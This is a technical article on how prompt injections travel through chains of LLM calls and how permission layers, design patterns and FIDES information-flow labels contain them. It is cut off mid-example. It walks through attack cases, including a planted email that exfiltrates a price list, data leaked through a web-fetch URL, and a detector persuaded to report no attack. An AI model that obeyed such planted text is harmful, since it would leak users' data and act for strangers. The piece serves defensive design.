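# Permission Enforcement and Prompt-Attack Detection in Chains of LLM Calls: Design and Testing

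## How a chain of LLM calls works and how a prompt attack travels through it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to follow the ones it receives. Many applications now handle a single request with a chain of calls to such a model, passing the output of one call, or of a tool, into the next. Some calls in the chain can read private data or trigger actions, such as sending an email. The chain often also takes in text from strangers, and a model may follow instructions in that text as if the user had given them. Text that has this effect is called a prompt attack, or prompt injection. Developers have two kinds of control against it. A permission layer is ordinary code outside the model that allows or blocks each action by fixed rules. A detector is a classifier, model or test that estimates whether a text or an action is part of an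 attack.

### Calls, tools and the loop between them

In a single LLM call, the application sends the model a block of text and gets text back. The block usually holds a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's request and any documents the task needs. All of it has to fit in the context window, along with descriptions of the available tools and the results those tools return. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of its documentation for the Claude models, defines the window as all the text the model can reference while generating a response, including the response itself. The window of the larger Claude models now holds a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), enough for thousands of short emails.

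A model on its own only produces text. To act, it produces a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies the arguments, and the application decides whether to run it. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. The loop goes like this:

1. The application sends the conversation to the model, along with a list of tools.
2. The model returns either a final answer or one or more tool calls.
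3. The application's code runs the requested functions.
4. The application adds the results to the conversation and sends the whole thing again.
5. The loop repeats until the model returns an answer without a tool call.

Outside text enters at step 4. Anthropic's format puts the tool result inside a user message, so a stranger's email reaches the model in the same kind of message as the user's own words, though in its own type of block.

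The application could refuse a function call at step 3. The sample code in OpenAI's *Function calling* includes a function that sends email. The code matches the function's name, takes the recipient and body from the model's arguments, and sends the message, rejecting only unrecognized function names. Documentation samples are deliberately short, and this one shouldn't be taken as a security design. OpenAI also offers a strict mode that makes the arguments fit the declared format, which guarantees that the recipient field contains text but doesn't check whose address it is.

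### A mail assistant with three calls

Suppose an employee asks a company's mail assistant to go through this morning's mail and sort out Thursday's meeting with the supplier. The application makes three LLM calls to handle the request.

- The **planner** gets the employee's request and produces a list of steps. It never sees any mail.
- The **reader** gets the incoming messages and produces a summary. It has no tools.
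- The **writer** gets the request, the plan and the summary. It can look things up in the employee's files and calendar, and its tools send replies and create calendar entries.

Now an outsider sends the employee an email that looks like a note about Thursday. The email contains a sentence, meant for the assistant, asking it to send the company's current price list to an outside address.

The reader summarises the message. The attack can proceed even if the reader makes no mistake, because a faithful summary of an email that asks for something will include the request. The summary now contains a line to the effect that the supplier would like the price list before the meeting. It no longer shows that the request came from a stranger, and the line now appears as an item in a report that the application's own component produced.

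The writer's context window then holds the developer's instructions, the employee's request to sort out the meeting, a plan with a step such as "reply to supplier", and the summary. Sending the price list looks like part of the job, so the writer produces a tool call with the outside address as recipient and the price list in the body. The application finds a known function and well-formed arguments and sends the message from the employee's account.

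Wherever the application tracks whom it is working for, it still identifies the employee. The session, request, plan and credentials are all hers. After the reader's call, the record no longer mentions the outsider. The chain lacks provenance, a record of who wrote a piece of data and what it was derived from. Labels that travel with the data are one way to supply it.

Splitting the work into three calls helped a little, since the reader had no tools for the attack to use. But the text then passed to a call that did have tools. Blocking that route requires deliberately restricting what the reader can pass to the writer, as known design patterns for such applications do.

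An attacker can also extract data without a mail-sending tool, by using a tool that appears only to read. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, describes an agent that looks up its user's account number, reads an email and shows her a summary. The task doesn't involve sending anything to anyone, but the agent also has a tool for fetching web pages. A planted instruction makes the agent request a page on the attacker's site with the account number in the address, and the attacker reads the number from the incoming request.

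### Direct and indirect attacks

The price-list email is an indirect attack because it arrives in content that the application reads. A direct attack arrives in the user's own turn, as when an employee types something designed to extract the developer's system prompt. If the application runs with only that employee's rights, a direct attack gets her little that she couldn't already reach. An indirect attacker has no account and acts through another user's.

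Direct attacks were reported first. Preamble privately reported the vulnerability to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to the company's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022) also dates the first report, by Jon Cefalu, to that month. Riley Goodside published examples in September, and a day later the programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022).

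The indirect kind followed in February 2023, when Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications. They listed personal assistants that can read email, access personal data and send mail among the likely targets. They pointed out that such an assistant could spread an attack like a worm, since it can receive the planted text and send it on. They also noted that an attacker may only need to state a goal and let the model work out the steps.

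Research has shifted since then. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys attack papers up to October 2025 and counts 17 on direct attacks and 20 on indirect ones. Most of the work on tool-using agents is in the indirect group. The survey also lists a supply-chain route, in which the attacker plants text in training data or in the application's reference database.

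An attack hidden in pasted text falls between direct and indirect. Greshake and colleagues describe a website that inserts an attack into text a visitor copies and then pastes into a chatbot, so a stranger's text arrives in the user's turn. Many defences treat everything in that turn as trusted, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) warns that pasted text makes the trust labels wrong from the start. "Untrusted data" is therefore best defined as any text that someone other than the developer or the authorised user could have written.

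### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Databases once had a fault that looks much the same. Applications query a database in a language called SQL, and an application was vulnerable if it built its query by joining its own SQL to whatever a visitor typed into a form. If the visitor typed a quotation mark followed by more SQL, the quotation mark ended the text field early and the database parsed the rest as a command. Parameterised queries fixed this. The application supplies a query with a placeholder for the visitor's text, which sets the query's structure before the text is inserted as a value, so the text can't become a command whatever it contains.

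Willison drew this parallel in the post that named the attack, and he hoped for a similar fix, an interface that takes instructions in one parameter and data in another. But according to an update to the post, OpenAI already had a model with separate fields for instruction and input, and attacks placed in the input field still worked. Goodside suggested wrapping the untrusted text in quotation marks within a fixed format, and another programmer found a way around that. Four days after the first post, Willison wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he thought parameterised prompts would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to implement on current model architectures.

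The placeholder works because SQL has a grammar, and a parser that distinguishes commands from values by their position in it. English has no such grammar, and an LLM has no such parser. The system prompt, the employee's request and the stranger's email become one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of them. Applications put separators between the parts, but Wang and colleagues observe that the model still processes the result as a single sequence, in which untrusted text can imitate trusted text. Training can strengthen a separator as a cue, but nothing enforces the boundary it marks. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements in which neither prompting nor further training reliably produced a usable separation between instructions and data.

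Security specialists disagree about what to learn from the comparison with SQL injection. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks it is dangerous because it encourages people to expect a complete fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025, he writes that an LLM is better understood as a confused deputy, a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that an LLM is "inherently confusable" and that an application that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for one. Narisetty and colleagues keep the comparison but emphasize that a change of structure stopped SQL injection after better recognition of malicious queries had failed. They conclude that if such a structure can't exist inside the model, it has to go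 outside.

In practice the two positions differ little. Under either one, the developer of the mail assistant would set fixed limits on what the writer can do, no matter what the writer has read.

### Detectors and permission layers

A detector could check the mail assistant's incoming email, the reader's summary or the writer's tool call. Its output is an estimate, and attackers can keep rewording their text. David C is especially wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, since there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. A detector that is itself an LLM also reads the text it is judging, so that text can influence it. In an example by Marco Buono in Willison's first post, the planted text asked the detector to report no attack, and the detector reported none. Detectors can still raise an alarm and reduce the number of attacks that get through, but they can't guarantee that the next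 attack will fail.

A permission layer sits between steps 2 and 3 of the loop, after the model produces a tool call and before any code runs it. For the mail assistant, one rule might let the writer send mail only to colleagues and people the employee has already written to. Even if the planted instruction took over the writer completely, the price list would stay inside the company, because the outside address would fail the check whether or not the email looked suspicious.

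The reference monitor, a component that checks every access against a policy, is much older than LLMs. It comes from Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), which addressed the US Air Force's wish to let people with different security clearances share one computer, assuming that some user might be hostile. The study concluded that designers have to build security in from the start, because adding it to a finished system would not work. A reference monitor has to meet three requirements: no access may bypass it, nobody may be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

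Each requirement can fail in a chain of LLM calls. If the developers give the writer another tool that runs short programs, a program can send email without going through the mail tool, and the recipient rule never applies. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a monitor placed around the agent's entire environment, points out that a defence that checks only the declared tools has to assume full coverage, because coverage depends on how the system was deployed. Tampering is possible if one of the assistant's own tools can edit the file that holds the rules. On size, Narisetty and colleagues note that a policy written by an LLM is hard to reconcile with the requirement that people be able to verify it.

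Two more principles come from a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, summarised in the notes *Protection of Information*. Least privilege means that each component gets only the rights it needs. The mail assistant's reader follows this principle because it has no tools. Dongol's summarising agent breaks it because it has a web tool that its task never uses. Default denial, which the paper calls "fail-safe defaults", means that a component has no access unless a rule grants it. If someone adds a tool to the writer and forgets to write a rule for it, the tool stays blocked.

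David C relays a short version of least privilege from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when an LLM processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The reader can still do its job under this rule. If the rule is applied strictly, though, the writer can't answer mail, because the summary it works from derives from a stranger's email, and a stranger has no right to send mail from the employee's account. Most of the design work on permission layers concerns how to relax the rule safely.

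Even a strict permission layer can't prevent all harm. Greshake and colleagues warned that planted text can make a model give a false summary of an email. If the summary shows the employee the wrong bank details for an invoice and she pays it herself, the payment involves no tool call for the permission layer to check.

### Measuring attacks and defences

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. If testers send the mail assistant 200 planted emails and the price list leaves the company 14 times, the rate is 7%. A tool call that the permission layer blocks doesn't count as a success, so if the writer produces the forbidden call 60 times and the layer blocks all 60, the rate is zero. The blocked calls are still worth recording because they indicate what would happen if the layer had a flaw.

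"The attacker's goal" also has to be defined carefully. In another of Dongol's examples, a user has authorised her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. A stranger's email instructs the assistant to send the calendar, and it does, but the stranger learns only what an honest meeting request would have revealed. If the same trick extracts a password reset code, the attacker gains something that no honest request would produce. A test that counts every obeyed instruction as a successful attack would score these two cases the same.

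The success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, so a reported rate means little without that number. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for indirect attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, in coding tasks: 4.7% success with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time. The reported 63.0% is lower, which suggests that some targets resist repeated attempts while others fail after a few. More recently, *Kairos* cites a public challenge in which participants who could keep revising their attacks defeated deployed defences.

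A rate of zero is also limited evidence of security. Anderson was already sceptical of "tiger teams", groups that demonstrated the weaknesses of standard commercial computer systems and of systems supposedly modified to be secure. He wrote that a team that breaks in has found a flaw, but if it fails, the security of the system is unknown.

Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the application still completes with a control switched on. It must be measured separately from security because, as Dongol points out, a monitor that denies every call is trivially secure. A detector's false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. An application that blocks whatever its detector flags will lose some harmless mail, which lowers utility. Wang and colleagues also measured time and token use, and found that some defences that act at the point of execution use up to three times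 the resources of the undefended agent.

Utility figures depend heavily on which tasks are tested. Wang and colleagues found that existing benchmarks mostly use tasks that the user's prompt specifies in full, which favours defences that ignore any requests in the incoming content. Such a defence would do well with "email the agenda to Tom" but badly with the request to sort out Thursday's meeting, where the employee wants the assistant to act on what the supplier wrote.

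## Design analysis: six ways to keep untrusted text from choosing actions

How much a permission layer can safely allow depends on how the developer has arranged the calls. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six arrangements for agents, meaning LLM applications that choose and make tool calls. They doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current language models, so their arrangements rule out some tasks to put firm limits on what an attack can do.

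All six patterns require that once a model has read untrusted data, that data cannot trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. At a minimum, the model must have no tool that could corrupt or leak protected data. Its output can also cause harm, because a link in a summary can leak private data and the summary's wording can influence a later call.

*Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, an article from the security consultancy NCC Group, argues that a model's privileges should drop to those of the least trusted author of text in its prompt. Under this strict rule, the application would switch off sensitive functions whenever a model is about to read untrusted text. The six patterns are designed to keep more of the task possible than this rule does, since it would leave the mail assistant unable to reply.

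### Action-selector

The strictest pattern uses the model only to translate a request into an action from a fixed list. A customer-service chatbot might have three actions: fetch a link to the customer's last order, point the customer to the password settings, or point them to the payment settings. The model picks one, ordinary code carries it out, and the result never goes back to the model. An action can also be a template, such as a database query with blanks for the model to fill in.

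A stranger's text can't influence the model's choice, because the model never reads it. A malicious user can still select anything on the list, so every entry has to be safe for every user. The pattern rules out any task in which the model must read what a tool returned. In a case study of an assistant that searches a user's files, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that most of the work would shift to writing the predefined commands. The assistant would lose most of the flexible searching that made an LLM attractive.

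### Plan-then-execute

Here tool results may return to the model, but only after it has fixed its list of actions. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe. Before reading any data, the model plans two tool calls, first to read today's calendar and then to send an email to John Doe's address. The body of the email is filled in later from the calendar data.

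Someone else may have put an event in that calendar with a planted instruction in its description. The instruction can't add a third call or change the recipient, because the plan already fixes both. But it can rewrite the whole body, so John Doe might receive a false schedule, or a request to approve a payment, from his own employee's account. This protection is a form of control-flow integrity, which covers the order of operations but not the data passing through them.

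The protection also depends on how many arguments the plan leaves open. Even if the file assistant's plan only allows finding and moving files, planted text could make the assistant search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

The pattern can't handle tasks in which one result determines the next action. *ActGuard* (2026) addresses this limitation with a system that audits each action before it runs. Its agent predicts only which tools are plausible for the next step, and the audit compares the action with that prediction but doesn't treat it as a list of permitted tools. This lets the agent change course, but it gives up the guarantee that a fixed list provides. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect the pattern to make a mail assistant only slightly less useful, since untrusted data should rarely determine which actions it takes. However, they note that "notify my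 regular collaborators" requires a plan that can send any number of messages to people the planner can't yet identify.

### Map-reduce

This pattern processes each document in its own isolated model call (the map step) and then combines the answers (the reduce step). For example, an assistant may have to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate call for each file returns yes or no for whether it is an invoice. The application collects the files marked yes, and another model writes and sends the email.

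The map step passes on only a yes or no for each file, so a malicious file can get itself counted as an invoice but can't affect the other files. Its author could have achieved the same by submitting something that looks like an invoice. This protection holds only if the model that sends the email attaches the files without reading them. File names need the same care, because an attacker may have chosen them too.

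A résumé screener can work the same way, with a separate call scoring each candidate and ordinary code ranking the scores. Candidates can inflate their own scores but can't lower a rival's. The pattern works poorly for tasks that require reading documents together, such as checking whether two emails contradict each other. Someone also has to choose the categories in advance, so a summary of product reviews will miss a defect that nobody thought to ask about.

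### Dual LLM

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and has the tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has none. Between them sits a controller, which is ordinary software. A request to summarise the latest email goes like this:

1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it under a name, VAR1.
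2. The controller does so, and tells the privileged model nothing about the contents.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller inserts the email into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to show VAR2 to the user, and the controller fills in the text.

The privileged model handles names and never receives the text they refer to, which programmers call passing a value by reference. Willison allows one exception. The quarantined model may return a choice from a fixed set of categories, provided that code checks the answer first.

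The attacker can still control what a variable contains. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the quarantined model finds an email address in untrusted text, and the privileged model passes the variable containing it to the mail tool. If the privileged model passes that variable as the recipient, the attacker may have chosen where the message goes, even though the model followed the pattern correctly. FIDES, one of the enforcement systems that Dongol discusses, adds labels to the dual LLM pattern so that a check before the tool call can depend on where a value came from.

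Dongol pessimistically assumes that the attacker chooses the quarantined model's answer and can compute it from everything in the query. A developer who accepts this won't put a secret and a stranger's email in the same query, unless the answer goes somewhere the secret is allowed to go. Willison adds that displaying the answer to the user can also do harm. Displaying an image can send private data to the site that hosts it, and persuasive text can get the user to paste her data into a web page.

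The tasks lost are those in which the privileged model must base a decision on the untrusted content. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that fixes software bugs. If its privileged model can't read the bug reports, it has to guess what is broken. The paper's design lets the quarantined model return whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, none of which has room for an instruction. In the paper's shopping agent, each product review becomes two integers, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. A dishonest reviewer can still earn a high score, and the paper's threat model excludes misleading content of that kind.

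Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are less strict in their case study of a software-engineering agent. They have the quarantined model convert outside documentation into a formal description of the available functions, for example with names of at most 30 characters, and they think an attack is unlikely to survive the conversion. But an attacker may still have written a 30-character name, and Jacob and colleagues' rule against free text would exclude it.

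Willison called his proposal "pretty bad". He worried most about complexity, because a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats the other protections. In April 2025 he added a note that a Google DeepMind paper had pointed out a potential flaw in the proposal and described a more developed system.

### Code-then-execute

The model can also write its plan as a program that calls tools and sends untrusted text to models without tools. For John Doe's schedule, the program would read the calendar, have a model format the result and email it. A program can include loops and conditions, so it can express tasks that a fixed list can't. A checker can also trace where each value goes before the program runs. The body of the email is as exposed as before, because it still comes from the calendar.

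In the case study of an agent that answers questions from a database, generated code does all the processing and no model reads the records, so a planted record can't give a model instructions. However, the agent also can't check whether the results answer the question and try another query if they don't. A malicious user might still get the model to write harmful code, so Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the connections it needs. A sandboxed program can still reveal confidential records in its output if it has permission to query them.

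### Context minimisation

Most of these patterns rely on the user's request being trustworthy. Context minimisation addresses attacks in the user's message, including text an honest user has pasted from a malicious website. The application deletes the request from the context once the request is no longer needed. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to grant a large discount, the model first turns the message into a database query. The application then removes the message, and the model writes its reply from the query results alone.

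The customer can still influence the query. In one case study, a chatbot answers questions about medicines by showing passages from the official leaflet. A user can't make it invent a passage but might steer the search so that it skips the warnings. Another chatbot summarises a patient's symptoms for a doctor and then explains the doctor's answer. An attack could survive in the summary, so a stronger version deletes the summary too before the model writes the explanation, but then the explanation can't respond to anything the patient said.

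### The case studies

The ten applications are the file assistant, the database agent, a mail and calendar assistant, a customer-service chatbot, a booking assistant, a product recommender, the résumé screener, the two medical chatbots and the software-engineering agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use the dual LLM pattern in five of them, more than any other pattern. They use context minimisation only in the three chatbots. They recommend building agents for particular applications and combining patterns, since no single pattern is likely to cover every threat.

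Some protections are simpler than any of the patterns. The booking assistant needs only the times when its user is free, so its calendar function can leave out event descriptions, where a stranger could have planted text.

### The mail assistant under three patterns

The request to sort out Thursday's meeting with the supplier shows how the patterns differ. The planted email comes from the outsider who wants the price list.

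Under **plan-then-execute**, the planner commits to four steps before anything opens the mail: read this morning's messages, read Thursday's calendar, send one reply to the supplier and create one calendar entry. It takes the supplier's address from the employee's address book, because a step that said "reply to the sender" would let the sender of the planted email receive the answer. No step opens the price list. If the planner had added a file search with the search terms left open, the planted text could have directed it to the price list, and the reply would have carried the prices to the supplier.

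Under the **dual LLM** pattern, the quarantined model drafts the reply from the messages and a list of free hours on Thursday. The privileged model sends the draft to the supplier without receiving its text. The draft can't contain the price list, because the controller never put it in the quarantined model's prompt. The draft could still contain a false statement or a further prompt attack aimed at the supplier's assistant. The privileged model also has no information about whether the supplier has proposed a time or cancelled, unless the quarantined model returns this as a choice from a fixed list.

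Under **code-then-execute**, the program selects messages from the supplier's address and has a model without tools extract one proposed time. The program rejects any answer that isn't a valid date and time. If the employee is free, it creates the entry and sends a standard confirmation; otherwise it offers other times in fixed wording. Most of the extra protection comes from accepting only a date and time and from using fixed wording, and the dual LLM version could do both.

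| Pattern | What the planted email can still change | What keeps the price list in | What the employee loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-then-execute | The wording of the reply and the details of the calendar entry | No step opens it, and the recipient is fixed | Any action that only the mail shows to be necessary |
| Dual LLM | The wording of the draft | The drafting model never receives it | Decisions that depend on what the supplier wrote |
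| Code-then-execute with a date field | The proposed time, if the email passes the sender check | The program never opens it, and the wording is fixed | Replies to anything other than a proposed time |

### Practices for every agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also list five practices that every agent should follow as far as possible. The first is to sandbox actions and give each one only the power it needs. For example, a standard command for finding files can also run programs on them, so the agent should get a function that only searches. Another practice is to make models produce output in a strict format, which software can enforce during generation.

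Users should log in, and the agent's access should never exceed theirs. In the arrangement NCC Group describes, the application's own code attaches the user's session credentials to each function call, and the function checks them as it would for any other request. The model does not supply the credentials or, where possible, the identity of the account the call affects.

The remaining practices rely on people. The agent should ask for confirmation before sensitive actions and show which data led to its answer. Both work less well when users see too many requests and stop reading them. Mail to colleagues should also require confirmation, because a planted instruction could ask a colleague to approve a security change or ignore an alert. Even an attentive user can miss private data hidden in a draft as invisible characters.

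### Implementing plan-then-execute

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) gives the most detailed guidance on building one of the patterns. The application has a planner, which may need no tools, and an executor, which carries out one step at a time. The plan names a single tool for each step, and the executor can use only that tool until the step ends. An attack that arrives during a calculation therefore can't send an email, even if a later step legitimately sends one.

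Limiting which tools an agent can call doesn't limit the arguments it passes to them. Del Rosario and colleagues provide a sample program for LangGraph, a library for building multi-step LLM applications. It follows the one-tool rule, but it gives the executor the results of all earlier steps and lets it write the arguments. Text from a web search in an early step could therefore change the name and contents of a file that a later step writes. *PlanGuard* (2026) compares arguments as well as tools. An isolated planner, given only the user's instruction and the tool definitions, lists the expected actions. The system approves a call that matches the list exactly and blocks any tool that isn't on it. If the tool matches but the arguments differ, a second check uses the user's instruction and the agent's stated reasoning. That reasoning is weak evidence, because the agent may have read the attack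 by then.

Attackers can also use tool descriptions to influence a plan, because a planner usually reads them before it writes the plan. In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues installed two fare calculators on an existing system designed to isolate apps from one another. One calculator's description included an instruction to leave out the other, and the planner followed it. In their own design, the planner sees only the user's request, plus any context from a fully trusted source, and writes a program around imaginary tools such as "file reader". A later stage matches each imaginary tool with the installed ones, judging every pair separately so that one app's description can't exclude another app.

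Plans also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a network error or an unexpected result. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend a re-planning step, in which a model receives the original goal, the plan and the outcome of every step so far. If those outcomes include text from tools, a model that has read untrusted data writes the new plan, and the guarantee no longer holds. The application could instead report failures to the planner as fixed codes. The original plan could also include alternatives, which Del Rosario and colleagues suggest to save time and tokens.

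They also want an expert to approve the whole plan before a high-stakes task begins, but in the user research they cite, people often accept a plan that is plausible but wrong, and they catch more errors when they approve a specific action. For the mail assistant, approving the plan would be a poor substitute for reading the email before it goes out. Planning first also adds overhead, since a single planning call for a complex task can use 3,000 to 4,500 tokens and the user waits for it to finish before anything happens.

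### Utility and implementation errors

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the patterns as having "provable resistance" to prompt injection, but they argue for each one informally, by tracing where untrusted text can go. Each argument applies to an application only if its code follows the design. An application that copies tool results into its planner's prompt after an error would still look like plan-then-execute on a diagram, so finding the fault takes a test or an inspection of the code. The planner can also make mistakes without any attack, such as picking the wrong supplier from the address book, and an application that follows the patterns will still carry them out.

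The utility notes in the case studies are judgements too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect the dual LLM pattern to reduce a mail assistant's usefulness only slightly, because the assistant shouldn't take new instructions from incoming mail. Jacob and colleagues list calendar scheduling among the tasks the standard pattern can't handle, because the privileged model has to act on what other people wrote. Arranging Thursday's meeting involves both mail and scheduling, and only trials on real tasks can show how often the restrictions would interfere.

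## Formal proof: labels that follow data from call to call

A plan that never opens the price list can't leak it, but it also can't help when the employee wants to send prices to a customer. Information-flow control instead decides what to allow while the assistant is running. Each piece of data carries a label that records how far to trust it and who may see it. Ordinary code works out the label of anything derived from that data, and the permission layer checks the labels before each tool call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes a system of this kind from Microsoft, called FIDES, and states mathematically what the labels guarantee, whereas the arguments for the design patterns were informal.

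### Labels and how they combine

A FIDES label has two main parts. The integrity part marks the data as trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality part can mark the data as public or secret, but a more useful version lists the people who may read it.

Suppose a model reads two documents and writes a text that draws on both. If either document is untrusted, so is the text. Its permitted readers are the people who may read both documents. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read the other, then only B and C may read the text:

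{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Integrity can also be a set of people, in this case everyone who could have written the data. These sets combine by union. If A, B and C could have written one document and B, C and D the other, any of the four could have contributed to the result:

{A, B, C} ∪ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D}

Combining data can therefore remove readers and add possible writers, but never the reverse. Labels only become more restrictive as data moves along the chain, unless someone writes a rule that relaxes them.

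The labels form a lattice. Some are stricter than others, and any two have a join, which is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. Each part of a label has two values, so there are four labels. Trusted public data has the least strict label, and untrusted secret data has the strictest. Neither of the other two labels, trusted secret (the price list) and untrusted public (a stranger's web page), is stricter than the other, and a text derived from both kinds of data gets the strictest label. Dorothy Denning described this use of lattices in 1976.

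### From a tool result to the next tool call

Labels enter the chain with the data that tools return. A tool result has a metadata field for labels, and a label can cover the whole result or a single part, such as the body of an email. The developer's instructions and the user's request normally start as trusted and public. FIDES then extends the usual loop between model and tools:

1. The application adds each new message to the conversation and updates the conversation's label to the join of its old label and the message's label.
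2. It sends the conversation to the model. Whatever the model returns gets the join of the labels of everything it received, including the tool descriptions.
3. If the model returns a tool call, the choice of tool and the arguments the model wrote all carry that label. The permission layer checks them against the policy before any code runs.
4. If the call runs, its result gets the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool read. Anything the tool writes to storage gets the same label.

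FIDES has no precise way to trace which parts of a prompt influenced the output, so the second step deliberately assumes that all of them did, even though the model may have ignored a stranger's email when it chose a tool. Siddiqui and other researchers have proposed finding the messages that matter to the answer and regenerating it from those alone, which would justify a less strict label. Costa and colleagues say their framework could include this method, but they leave it out.

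The mail assistant shows how much this pessimism can cost. This morning's mail contains the supplier's note about Thursday and the outsider's email asking for the price list. Each message is untrusted, and its permitted readers are its sender and the employee. Once a single model has read both, the only permitted reader of its output is the employee:

{employee, supplier} ∩ {employee, outsider} = {employee}

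The permission layer can now block sending the price list to the outsider. But the labels also justify blocking a legitimate reply to the supplier, because that reply might contain something from the outsider's email.

### Two policies

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies for the check before a tool call. The **action policy** covers consequential actions, and permits one only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The **confidentiality policy** covers calls that send data, and permits one only if every recipient is allowed to read the data. For a message to a group chat, the recipients are everyone in the chat. A request for a web page also sends data, since the site's owner can read the address, so the owner counts as a recipient.

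If an application uses only the confidentiality policy, planted text can still trigger tool calls, but those calls can't send data directly to anyone the data's label excludes. The outsider's email might get the assistant to delete other messages, but not to send the outsider the price list.

If the system uses only the action policy, confidential data can leave the company when the decision to send it came from trusted input. Security researchers call this robust declassification. People often want this behavior, such as when the employee asks the assistant to send prices to a customer who isn't among the list's permitted readers. Requiring both policies gives the strongest protection, but it would block that request.

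For sending email, Costa and colleagues tested a looser combination that allows a message if it satisfies either policy, with an extra check for untrusted links. The price list still can't go to the outsider once the planted email has influenced the conversation, because the call violates both policies. The employee's request to send prices to a customer passes because the request is trusted.

The version of the action policy they tested, on bank transfers and other tools, also ignores the labels of the arguments. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay an invoice, and a quarantined model copies the account number from it. The decision to pay is trusted, so the policy would allow the transfer even if a stranger had written the account number. Checking the arguments' labels as well would prevent this, but it would also block payment of any invoice whose details came from untrusted data.

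### Hiding data in variables

FIDES avoids some of this lost usefulness by using the variables from Willison's dual LLM pattern. The planner, the privileged model here, works with names for data it hasn't read. Unlike the original pattern, FIDES hides data only if showing it would make the conversation's label stricter.

After each tool call, code checks each part of the result. If a part's label is no stricter than the conversation's, the planner sees that part. Otherwise the code stores the part and its label under a new name and shows the planner only the name. In a list of emails, the planner might see the times generated by the mail system, but only the new names for the subjects and bodies. The conversation's label stays the same, so reading the inbox doesn't restrict later calls. If the conversation is already untrusted, the planner can see untrusted text directly, because hiding it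 would no longer help.

When the planner uses a name as an argument, the application substitutes the stored data and its label. A trusted call can then carry an untrusted argument, and the policy can treat each argument differently. For example, it can require a message to have a trusted recipient but allow its body to use web search results.

This lets the mail assistant answer the supplier. A quarantined model drafts the reply from the supplier's message alone, so the employee and the supplier may both read the draft. The outsider's email is in another variable, so it doesn't affect the draft's label. However, if the draft also uses free hours from the employee's private calendar, the employee becomes its only permitted reader. The message then fails the confidentiality policy and can be sent only under the looser combination, because the employee's request is trusted.

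An attacker can still corrupt the text. Costa and colleagues note that in a summary task, an email might instruct the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. The result keeps its untrusted label, and a stricter policy could refuse to send it.

Variables alone aren't enough when the planner's next step depends on the hidden data, such as when the user asks the assistant to complete today's tasks in a to-do app. FIDES has an "inspect" tool that reveals a variable's contents to the planner, but using it adds the variable's label to the conversation.

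As in the dual LLM pattern, the planner can first ask a quarantined model for a restricted answer, such as yes or no, to limit what the answer reveals. FIDES also records the answer's type in the label and ranks types by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer ranks below a choice from a fixed list, which ranks below free text. A policy may then allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block untrusted free text.

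### Is there a meeting request?

One of the example tasks shows these parts working together. The user asks the assistant to read the top three emails, check whether any of them asks for a meeting, and create the calendar event if one does. A planner that read the emails itself would choose the calendar call after reading untrusted text, so the call would fail the action policy. FIDES handles the task in five calls:

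1. The planner calls the mail tool. The application stores the three emails in a variable, called MAIL here, and the conversation stays trusted.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether MAIL contains a meeting request, and allows only yes or no. The application stores the reply as ANSWER, with the label "untrusted, yes or no".
3. The planner inspects ANSWER. The conversation now contains one untrusted value and takes on its label. If the answer is no, the planner stops here.
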